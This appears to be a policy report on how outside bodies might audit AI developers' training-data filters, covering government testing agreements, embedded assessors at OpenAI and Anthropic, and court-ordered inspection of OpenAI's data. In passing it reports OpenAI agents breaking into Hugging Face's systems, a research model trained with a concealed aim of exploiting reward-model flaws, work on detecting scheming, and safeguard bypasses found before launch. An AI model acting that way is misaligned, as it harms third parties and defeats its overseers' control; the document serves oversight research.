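On 11 December 2025, the British government and Google DeepMind announced two agreements. The broader one is the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Much of it concerns public services and scientific research. On security, Google DeepMind promises AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models and a fuller exchange of technical information about what they can do. The memorandum lasts 36 months and is not legally binding. It doesn't mention training data or filtering, and its only terms on sharing data concern privacy law.

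The other is a research agreement between AISI and Google DeepMind. Writing for the company, Isaac and Larter (2025) say in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that it includes access to "our proprietary models, data and ideas". AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists "shared access to data and ideas". "Data" could mean the training corpus, but it could just as well mean test results or usage statistics. The research plans make the corpus seem less likely, because they cover monitoring a model's written reasoning, the social and emotional effects of AI, and its impact on the economy, and none of these obviously requires reading a model's training data.

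AISI has worked with Anthropic on training data, in the experiment that planted 250 malicious documents, but the models were built for research. It usually works on finished models, and had tested more than 30 by April 2026, according to the AI minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026).

The American counterpart, a Commerce Department body known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has similar arrangements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in August 2024, and the centre has since renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The centre evaluates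 models before and after release and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Like DSIT's memorandum, the announcement covers models and doesn't mention training data.

Two terms of the American agreements would still be useful to someone checking a filter. Developers frequently reduce or remove the safeguards on the models they give the centre, which makes it easier to tell whether a model lacks a piece of knowledge or its safeguards are blocking the answer. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which would suit an auditor who had to read the documents a filter removed.

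### Legal powers to compel access

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or its training data. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British AI safety law. The committee notes that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company.

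Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a case of this kind that the House of Lords had already debated. In June 2026, a member said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested them before launch. Any judgment of Anthropic's decision depends heavily on whether it fixed the weaknesses first, but AISI couldn't have stopped the release either way.

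Another government can also cut off AISI's access. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI had resumed testing by October 2026, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A similar interruption would be much worse for a corpus audit, which could take months, than for a week-long test.

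The American centre doesn't appear to have the power to compel access either. NIST says its evaluations rest on agreements with developers and that the resulting product changes are voluntary. Congress is considering several proposals. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) describes one of them, a draft by Anthropic that would require the largest developers to undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, rather than by the government itself.

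The British committee also recommends a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of developers' safety claims, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. This recommendation comes closer to what a filter audit needs, since "We removed weapons-relevant biology from the training data" is such a claim. The government has not committed to a new regulator. Its own plans from October contain "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

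### The self-review threat

Accountants use the term "self-review threat" for the risk that auditors will fail to judge properly something that they or their own firm produced earlier. Honest auditors can fail in this way, because people tend to miss their own mistakes for the same reasons they made them, and finding one is embarrassing. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars an accounting firm from designing the financial information systems of a listed company whose accounts it audits.

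For a training-data filter, the clearest case would be if AISI advised a developer on its word list and threshold and later reported on how well the filter worked. The agreements don't describe AISI doing this for any company. But Narayan told Parliament that AISI works with companies "to assess model safeguards and suggest mitigations", so it already does both jobs for other kinds of safeguard. When a company adopts one of AISI's suggestions and AISI tests the next model, AISI is partly testing its own suggestion.

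A weaker form of the threat can arise without any contact between AISI and the developer. A company could download the *Deep Ignorance* filter and adapt it. AISI would then be judging a method that its own staff had described in print as effective, and would probably test it with labelled documents from the same source as the filter. Even impartial auditors could miss what the filter missed.

AISI's dependence on Google DeepMind's goodwill is a separate problem, and probably the more serious one today. The company gives AISI early access to models, joint publications and its researchers' time, and could withdraw all of these after a harsh report. AISI would therefore have a reason to be lenient even if it had never seen the filter before.

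### Combining the roles safely

There is still a good case for letting one body do both research and audits. Few people outside AI companies have filtered hundreds of billions of tokens, and those who have are less likely to be misled by a classifier's high score on synthetic documents. Research also builds the trust that gets AISI access to unreleased models. Isaac and Larter present the research agreement as an extension of testing that began in November 2023, so in this case cooperation on testing led to cooperation on research.

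The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* proposes keeping AISI out of regulation to protect that trust. AISI would be an independent technical body that develops evaluation methods and supports outside assessments of developers' safety practices. The paper argues that AISI would risk its standing as a trusted and independent source of advice if it also enforced rules. The Commons committee likewise wants AISI to supply technical evidence while a separate regulator enforces the law.

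Moving enforcement to another body doesn't remove the self-review threat. A new regulator would have few people who understood filters and would probably ask AISI for an opinion. If AISI had helped design the filter in question, the regulator would receive a biased opinion. The regulator would need to require AISI to declare any earlier involvement, and would need another adviser for those cases.

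If AISI carried out audits itself, it would help to keep staff who had advised a developer off the audit and have someone outside both teams approve the report. Britain has some experience of this from its review of Huawei's equipment, where it separated the engineers who examined the code from the board that oversaw them. Separation would counter individual pride better than institutional pride, because both teams would still work for AISI, and a bad finding would embarrass it.

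An easier option would be for AISI and a developer to publish what advice AISI had given, which data it could inspect and whether the developer could block or edit the results. The research agreement with Google DeepMind would be a good place to start, since neither announcement explains what "data" means. Readers could then decide how far to discount an audit's result, although disclosure wouldn't make a conflicted auditor more objective.

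A statutory mandate would do the most to reduce AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill. If the law required developers to open their training corpora, AISI would have less to lose by criticising them. The law would also have to protect AISI from pressure by ministers, as recent events at the American centre show. Officials have asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that the government could soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring more money and attention. For an auditor, ceasing to publish would be the more serious problem,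 because the purpose of a confidential audit is to tell outsiders what the auditor concluded about data they cannot see.

Both AISI and the smaller American centre could afford this job if a developer gave them access. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. The three-month run of the *Deep Ignorance* filter over 32 trillion tokens would cost about half a million dollars, at $3 an hour for each of the 80 processors.

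A simple technical remedy for the shared blind spots is to have someone else choose the test documents. Biologists with no part in AISI's research could assemble a labelled set from other sources, covering subjects and kinds of writing that WMDP leaves out, and keep it from both the developer and the AISI staff who had advised on the filter. AISI could then apply its usual expertise and use this set to audit a filter modelled on its own work.

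## Outside assessors inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

AISI mostly tests finished models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let researchers from nonprofits and private research firms work on their premises, with company devices and access to some internal records. Some of these embedded assessors may see source code and training data. In January, Charnock and colleagues could find no outside evaluator with close to that much access.

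In July a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. Both companies then signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with outside evaluators.

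### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and assesses their risks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

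METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR can then tell readers what kind of material is missing and whether it thinks the redaction was justified. These terms would suit an auditor of a training-data filter. The reported categories don't mention filter settings or the make-up of a dataset, but Anthropic calls training information commercially sensitive. An auditor would therefore want to settle in advance whether a filter's error rates could be published.

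METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can still publish without approval. In the bottom tier, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Although SecureBio has the most restrictive terms of the evaluators that Anthropic has named, it is probably the best qualified of them to judge a filter for weapons-relevant biology.

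Anthropic's reason for the arrangement would apply equally well to auditing a training-data filter. The company says it can't publish everything that bears on safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see the material and report their evidence and conclusions. It compares this to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the legal power that bank inspectors have and METR, which is at Anthropic by invitation, lacks.

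### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive what OpenAI calls "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and training data (quoted in ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The terms vary a good deal between assessors.

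Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. It is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether OpenAI's training rewards models for subverting the company's control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. They get relevant code, datasets and records of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards good attempts. They can also query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has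 agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information in them, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its findings. It can publish what it learns in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Under the same rule, if an engineer told a filter auditor that a batch of licensed journals had skipped the filter, the auditor would need independent evidence, such as job logs, to report it without OpenAI's confirmation.

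Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests of alignment, or how far a model behaves as its developer intends. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed public account of any of these agreements. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks from early December. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw written reasoning. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

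OpenAI can request redactions from Transluce's report, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. People outside the company's management therefore see any unfavourable finding, though the public may never learn of it.

METR's task at OpenAI is much narrower than at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using samples of checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records. It can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

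Goodfire, which develops tools for studying how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

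The table compares these terms with those of an earlier exercise, in which METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the earlier access terms.

| Arrangement | Length | Outside staff | Training data they may see | Contact with employees | Control over publication | Can they disclose redactions? |
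|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Unclear | 6 | Access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | METR decides; narrow grounds for redaction | Yes, and dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 4 months | 6 | Relevant datasets and reinforcement learning records | Staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest names | Apollo writes the reports; OpenAI can request redactions | Yes, including their effect on conclusions |
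| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | Unclear | Transcripts from earlier training runs | Researchers approved by OpenAI | Transluce writes the report; OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Yes, if they meaningfully affect conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Samples from one reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; it analyses models during training | Unclear | Goodfire will publish some findings | Unclear |
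| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, earlier exercise | 3 weeks | 2 | None mentioned; internal code and documentation | Some technical staff | Broad public summary only; OpenAI could redact | No |

In the earlier exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary that didn't indicate what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce got better terms on disclosing redactions. Such disclosure takes little effort from a developer and helps readers a great deal, since they can at least give a finding less weight if they know that OpenAI withheld the evidence for it.

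### Pretraining data and filters are outside the announced scopes

None of the announced scopes covers pretraining data or the filters that remove hazardous documents from it. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The training data mentioned in Apollo's agreement is data relevant to whether a model learned to subvert its developer. Unfiltered papers on pathogens would have little bearing on that question.

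METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to an audit of training data and filtering. METR is allowed to assess the company's safety practices, and filtering hazardous text out of a corpus is a safety practice that Anthropic's researchers have published on. METR could therefore plausibly ask for the filter's logs without negotiating a new agreement. Its recent work has covered other topics, however. In October and November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on the risks of automating research and development.

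Adding a filter audit to an existing arrangement would be easier than setting up a new one. The assessors already have desks, approved devices, confidentiality terms and a way to contest redactions. They would also need a biologist with permission to read hazardous documents, and access to the systems that prepare the pretraining corpus. Those systems may belong to a different team from the one that runs reinforcement learning.

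### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

Much of the criticism compares the November terms with Altman's promise in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

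Three of these critics, all former OpenAI safety researchers quoted by Zvi, regard the new terms as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the talks were happening when Altman had already made that promise. OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they give other employees a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

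Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the complaint about access doesn't rely only on the magazine's account. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

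OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask the company to confirm what they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover more models and include information on how test results influence release decisions.

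These limits would hamper a filter audit more than a study of model behaviour. An assessor with a checkpoint can test it in ways that nobody at OpenAI thought of. A dataset that never went through the filter is much harder to find within an agreed scope, because someone has to know that it exists. That person may be a data engineer whom the company had no reason to put on a list, and the evidence may be a two-line Slack message. A filter audit checks whether a company follows its own practices, and Zvi points out that none of the four assessments does this for OpenAI's safety practices and commitments.

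### The fear that assessors will carry secrets to rivals

AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to competitors, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. In the earlier monitoring exercise, OpenAI had someone accompany the two researchers on site, and they worked on company devices that "never left the premises". OpenAI's protocols for the new assessments include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

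The assessors also take their own precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Other METR staff may not know which developer METR is working with. This addresses the worry about one organisation serving both OpenAI and Anthropic, provided the same people don't work on both.

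*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, July 2026) distinguishes between diffuse and concentrated secrets. Training data is a diffuse secret because it is valuable only in bulk. A developer can keep the data on its own machines and limit how much anyone can copy out, and an assessor who remembers a few hundred documents takes away nothing of commercial value. Concentrated secrets, such as a detail of an algorithm or the source of a dataset, fit into a sentence or two. Network controls can't stop an assessor from remembering them, so the main protection is a non-disclosure agreement.

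By this reasoning, a developer should worry more about handing over its list of sources than about letting an auditor search its corpus. But an auditor needs that list to check whether the filter ran on everything. The developer could replace the source names with codes and give a document count for each, so that the auditor could confirm that source 14 went through the filter without learning what it was. The auditor would then have to trust the developer's description of which sources contain chemistry or biology. Hazardous documents are also an exception to Apollo's rule, because a single document can be a concentrated secret.

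### Six days on site after the Hugging Face attack

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how limited time and the volume of material can constrain assessors even when they have access. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another AI safety nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI. The company first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

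The investigators had far more material than they could read. According to Mother Jones, they wrote in their report that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment and reliability they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analyses often missed key details, or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. The investigators therefore had to spend part of a short visit deciding which of the agents' answers to believe.

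A corpus audit would have the same problem on a much larger scale. Three people who each read one document a minute for six eight-hour days would read 8,640 documents. In the hypothetical corpus from the first section, about one document in 500,000 was still hazardous after filtering, so they would have less than a 2 percent chance of finding one. Apollo's six assessors, if they did nothing else for 80 working days, would read about 230,000 documents, and their chance of finding one would still be below 50 percent.

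An auditor would therefore have to use software, probably another AI model, to choose what to read. The auditor would then be checking one classifier with another that makes its own errors. The auditor could measure those errors by rereading a sample of the second model's decisions, but that takes time, and the Hugging Face investigators had hardly any.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects similar trouble at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that assessors with an employee's access also have an employee's volume of material to read, including incident reports, internal reviews and training records. In his experience of large security audits, two auditors make real findings in the areas they have time to reach and leave the rest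 unexamined. His objection is stronger against a claim to have assessed a whole company than against an audit of one filter, where six people with complete job logs could reasonably trace every source.

### Evidence on the value of training data

An experiment at Anthropic gives some indication of how much training data helps an auditor. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim involved reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

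Four teams had three days to find a model's hidden aim, without knowing what it was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only query the model and failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, studying the model's internal workings and trying to provoke revealing answers.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants auditors to see data, but four teams are a small sample, and the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't separate the value of the data from that of the weights. The search was also easier than a search for residual hazardous data would be. The invented documents all dealt with flaws in reward models, so a team that found one revealing document could use it to choose search terms for the rest. Hazardous documents that a filter missed may have nothing else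 in common. The teams could also rely on having the right data, since Anthropic had set up the game and wanted a fair contest.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) also study what data is worth to an auditor, but by "data" they mean queries to the model. Their results therefore apply to black-box testing and can't be used to estimate the value of access to a training corpus.

### Data inspections

In its July article, Apollo Research proposed that outsiders routinely examine how developers train their models. One of its three proposed kinds of examination is "data inspections", in which the inspector would examine the example answers from which a model learns, the tasks and reward models used in reinforcement learning, and the records of the model's attempts. All of this belongs to post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant, and Apollo's list does not include the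 pretraining corpus.

Apollo argues that inspectors need to see the data because tests of a model show only how it behaves in those tests. If a model schemes in a test, the inspector still needs to know whether real training rewarded scheming, and whether the cause was one bad dataset or a pressure spread across hundreds of tasks. Apollo expects developers to prefer blaming one dataset because that is easier to fix. A developer whose filter has let something through would have a similar incentive to blame a single faulty source.

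Apollo suggests several ways to start without exposing too much, and they would work fairly well for a pretraining corpus. One is to find two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave differently, and share only the data used between them. A filter auditor could test successive checkpoints on hazardous biology and ask for the data that preceded a jump in the scores. This method would miss knowledge that built up gradually from many documents.

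Another suggestion is to practise on an old training run, whose secrets have lost much of their value. This would work well for a filter that a developer reuses, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, although the auditor would have to test the filter again on the newer corpus.

In Apollo's most cautious option, the inspector writes instructions for an AI grader, and the developer runs the grader on the data and returns only the scores, so the inspector never sees the data. This closely resembles the OpenMined trial, but with a language model instead of the one-word search. Apollo thinks inspectors will almost certainly need some raw examples to improve their instructions, and proposes returning only the highest-scoring ones or those on which different graders disagree. For weapons-relevant text, the disputed examples would be safer to read, because the highest-scoring ones would be the most dangerous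 documents in the corpus.

The "process review" in the same article may be the easiest part to adopt. The developer records each change it made during training and what prompted it, then shares the log, possibly with redactions. For a filter, the log would show when someone loosened the threshold or exempted a source, and why. Apollo expects developers to find this much easier to accept than opening their data.

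Apollo also argues that such examinations need not delay a release because, unlike tests of the final model, they can run during training. A filter audit could start even earlier, because a developer has to filter text before training on it. If an auditor found an unfiltered archive then, the developer could rerun the filter for a small fraction of the cost of retraining the model.

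## Court-ordered inspection of OpenAI's training data

Unlike METR and Apollo, which work inside AI companies by invitation, the lawyers and experts who searched OpenAI's training data in autumn 2024 were trying to win lawsuits against the company. Their clients, who include the New York Times and the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, say OpenAI infringed copyright by training its models on their work. They needed to search the data to show how much of that work OpenAI had used.

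### How the plaintiffs gained access

In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The side holding the evidence can hand over copies or let its opponent inspect the originals, and OpenAI chose inspection. In September 2024, authors suing the company in California, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, agreed with it on a protocol for the inspection. The inspection was the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view its training data, according to Futurism. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge then adopted the protocol, which made it binding.

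The New York cases were more contentious. The Times sued in December 2023 and two months later asked for a list of every item in the training datasets. OpenAI offered to let it inspect the pretraining data "that it locates after a reasonable search". At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI's lawyers said that neither side could search the data quickly, and proposed a tightly controlled room that became known as the sandbox. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the sandbox, though she asked why it would be more efficient for the plaintiffs to search the data. This account comes from a motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), the name used in court by the Times, the Daily News group and three other publishers.

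The Times, the Daily News group and OpenAI agreed on an inspection protocol on 4 October 2024, more than seven months after the first request. OpenAI blames the plaintiffs for the delay, saying that the data was available from early June and that the October protocol was effectively the one it had offered months earlier. By November, the Authors Guild's side had also inspected the data.

### The inspection rules

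The plaintiffs worked under protective orders, which limit who may see confidential evidence and how they may use it. A court can punish anyone who violates one. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which the New York authors negotiated with OpenAI and Microsoft, contains the most detailed rules. These rules cover source code but leave training data to a separate protocol that the parties were still discussing. The table compares the source code rules with the terms for training data. The California terms come from Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) and TechStory, and the publishers' terms come from court filings.

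| | Training data, California authors | Training data, news publishers | Source code, New York authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | OpenAI's San Francisco office | One room in San Francisco | Office of the code's owner or its lawyers, or another agreed place |
| Machine | Secured computer | OpenAI laptops; virtual machines for searching | Standalone computer as powerful as those the owner uses for the code |
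| Network | None | Private network behind firewalls | None |
| Visitors' devices | No phones, computers or cameras | Unclear | None |
| Notes | On a supplied computer, transferred daily under supervision; no training data in notes | Unclear | Same daily transfer; function names allowed, but no lines of code |
| Copies | Unclear | Unclear | Paper printouts, at most 50 consecutive pages; the owner can object |
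| People | Visitors sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement | Lawyers and experts | Outside lawyers and up to three approved outside experts |
| Software | Unclear | OpenAI installed tools on request | On seven days' notice; the owner cannot refuse unreasonably |

The source-code rules also require five business days' notice of a first visit, including the names of those attending. The owner may watch the reviewers only from outside the room, and only to make sure they don't copy or transmit code. An auditor would want these limits on watching too, since a developer that could read the screen would learn what the auditor suspected.

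An offline computer is adequate for reading source code, but it can't do much with several hundred terabytes of text. For the publishers, OpenAI put the data in a dedicated storage system and connected it to a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) powerful enough to search it. An audit of a large corpus would need a similar setup, so the secure room would hold little more than a keyboard and a screen.

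The publishers' experts wrote and ran their own searches. If the two sides disagreed about a search or a tool, their lawyers had to negotiate before they could take the matter to Judge Wang.

### Searching hundreds of terabytes

The News Plaintiffs told Judge Wang in a joint letter with OpenAI dated 1 November 2024 that the first weeks had gone badly. They counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said they had lost many hours of access as a result. They also said OpenAI had refused to install some software, installed other packages late or wrongly, and shut down searches that were still running. Their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the sandbox and were "nowhere near done".

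OpenAI replied in the same letter that the plaintiffs' experts had overwhelmed the file system with badly written searches, and that the disruptions stopped once the experts learned to manage the machine's resources. It said it had installed hundreds of tools, along with tens of gigabytes of the plaintiffs' own data, but complained of hundreds of irrelevant requests, including some for mapping and audio software and for programs that didn't exist. It had also offered to run the more clearly defined searches itself, but said the plaintiffs hadn't supplied the details it needed.

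The plaintiffs still found millions of their works by searching the datasets in those 27 person-days, far more than they could have found by reading.

The plaintiffs still could not tell which models OpenAI had trained on which works, so they asked Judge Wang to make OpenAI identify the works used for each of eight model families, from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that their formal requests covered nearly 20 million works, amounted to almost 500 million separate questions, and were not yet due for an answer. A filter auditor would face the same problem, because stored data does not by itself show what a released model was trained on.

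### The loss of the search results

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers couldn't use the results to work out where OpenAI had used their articles. Futurism reports that the publishers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. The publishers said they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*.

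OpenAI denies that it destroyed any data. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, it says that a change the Times requested to the machine's setup wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which the plaintiffs should not have used for storage. It says the plaintiffs only had to run the searches again.

OpenAI and the publishers agree that OpenAI's engineers changed the machine and that the folder structure disappeared. They disagree about who was at fault and how much work was lost. A search is easy to repeat only if the programs that ran it survive, and the publishers say that OpenAI erased those too. An auditor could avoid such a dispute by taking away a copy of the programs and results each evening, after an output check, as the source-code reviewers may do with their notes.

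### What OpenAI could already search

After the loss, the publishers spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish the company, claiming that it had been able to search its data all along. They rely mainly on the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee whom the court had ordered to testify again because he was poorly prepared the first time. According to the publishers, OpenAI had built tools to find their content in its training datasets as part of Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study how often its models reproduced copyrighted text.

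OpenAI told the court in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and that it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). It had argued earlier that the Giraffe tool did not do what the plaintiffs asked for. That may be true, since a tool built to study copying by a model wouldn't necessarily be able to list every Times article in a corpus. The public can't judge because most of the relevant testimony is redacted.

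According to the publishers' motion, for months OpenAI opposed handing over a set of 78 million ChatGPT conversations. In May 2026 it told the publishers that the set had been on their inspection machine since April 2025. They suspect that OpenAI hid it there. Even if it didn't, experts with strong reason to look had access to the dataset for a year without recognising it. An auditor would therefore need an index that describes each dataset, and someone at the company who has to answer questions about it.

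### The cases in 2026

In April 2025 a judicial panel moved twelve copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft to New York, under District Judge Sidney Stein (Sterne Kessler, *IP Hot Topic*). Much of the dispute since then has been over ChatGPT's conversation logs. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million of them with users' identities removed (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026).

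OpenAI had first produced those logs with 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, about 950 per conversation, and Judge Wang called the result unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. A developer that redacted personal details from a training corpus before an audit could likewise make the corpus unusable for the auditor, even with good intentions.

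In September both sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. The publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, while OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. These figures measure different things, and each side supplied the figure that helps its case. Even so, the contrast illustrates how little one can learn about a model's training data from its answers.

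The final written arguments were due on 6 November. In late November, OpenAI's list of filings and rulings in the case, which is skewed towards its victories, showed no decision on the September motions or on the publishers' request for sanctions.

### What a safety audit could borrow

The lawsuits weaken the argument that a corpus is too secret for outsiders to search. OpenAI opened its training data to plaintiffs who were seeking damages from it. It has publicly accused the Times of invading users' privacy and manipulating prompts, but not of leaking training data. This is only weak evidence that nothing leaked, since a company might keep quiet about a leak. Other developers have had to accept similar demands. Anthropic and a group of authors negotiated an inspection protocol for training data and source code in early 2025. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a California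 order that made an AI developer hand over a training dataset, with the security terms under seal.

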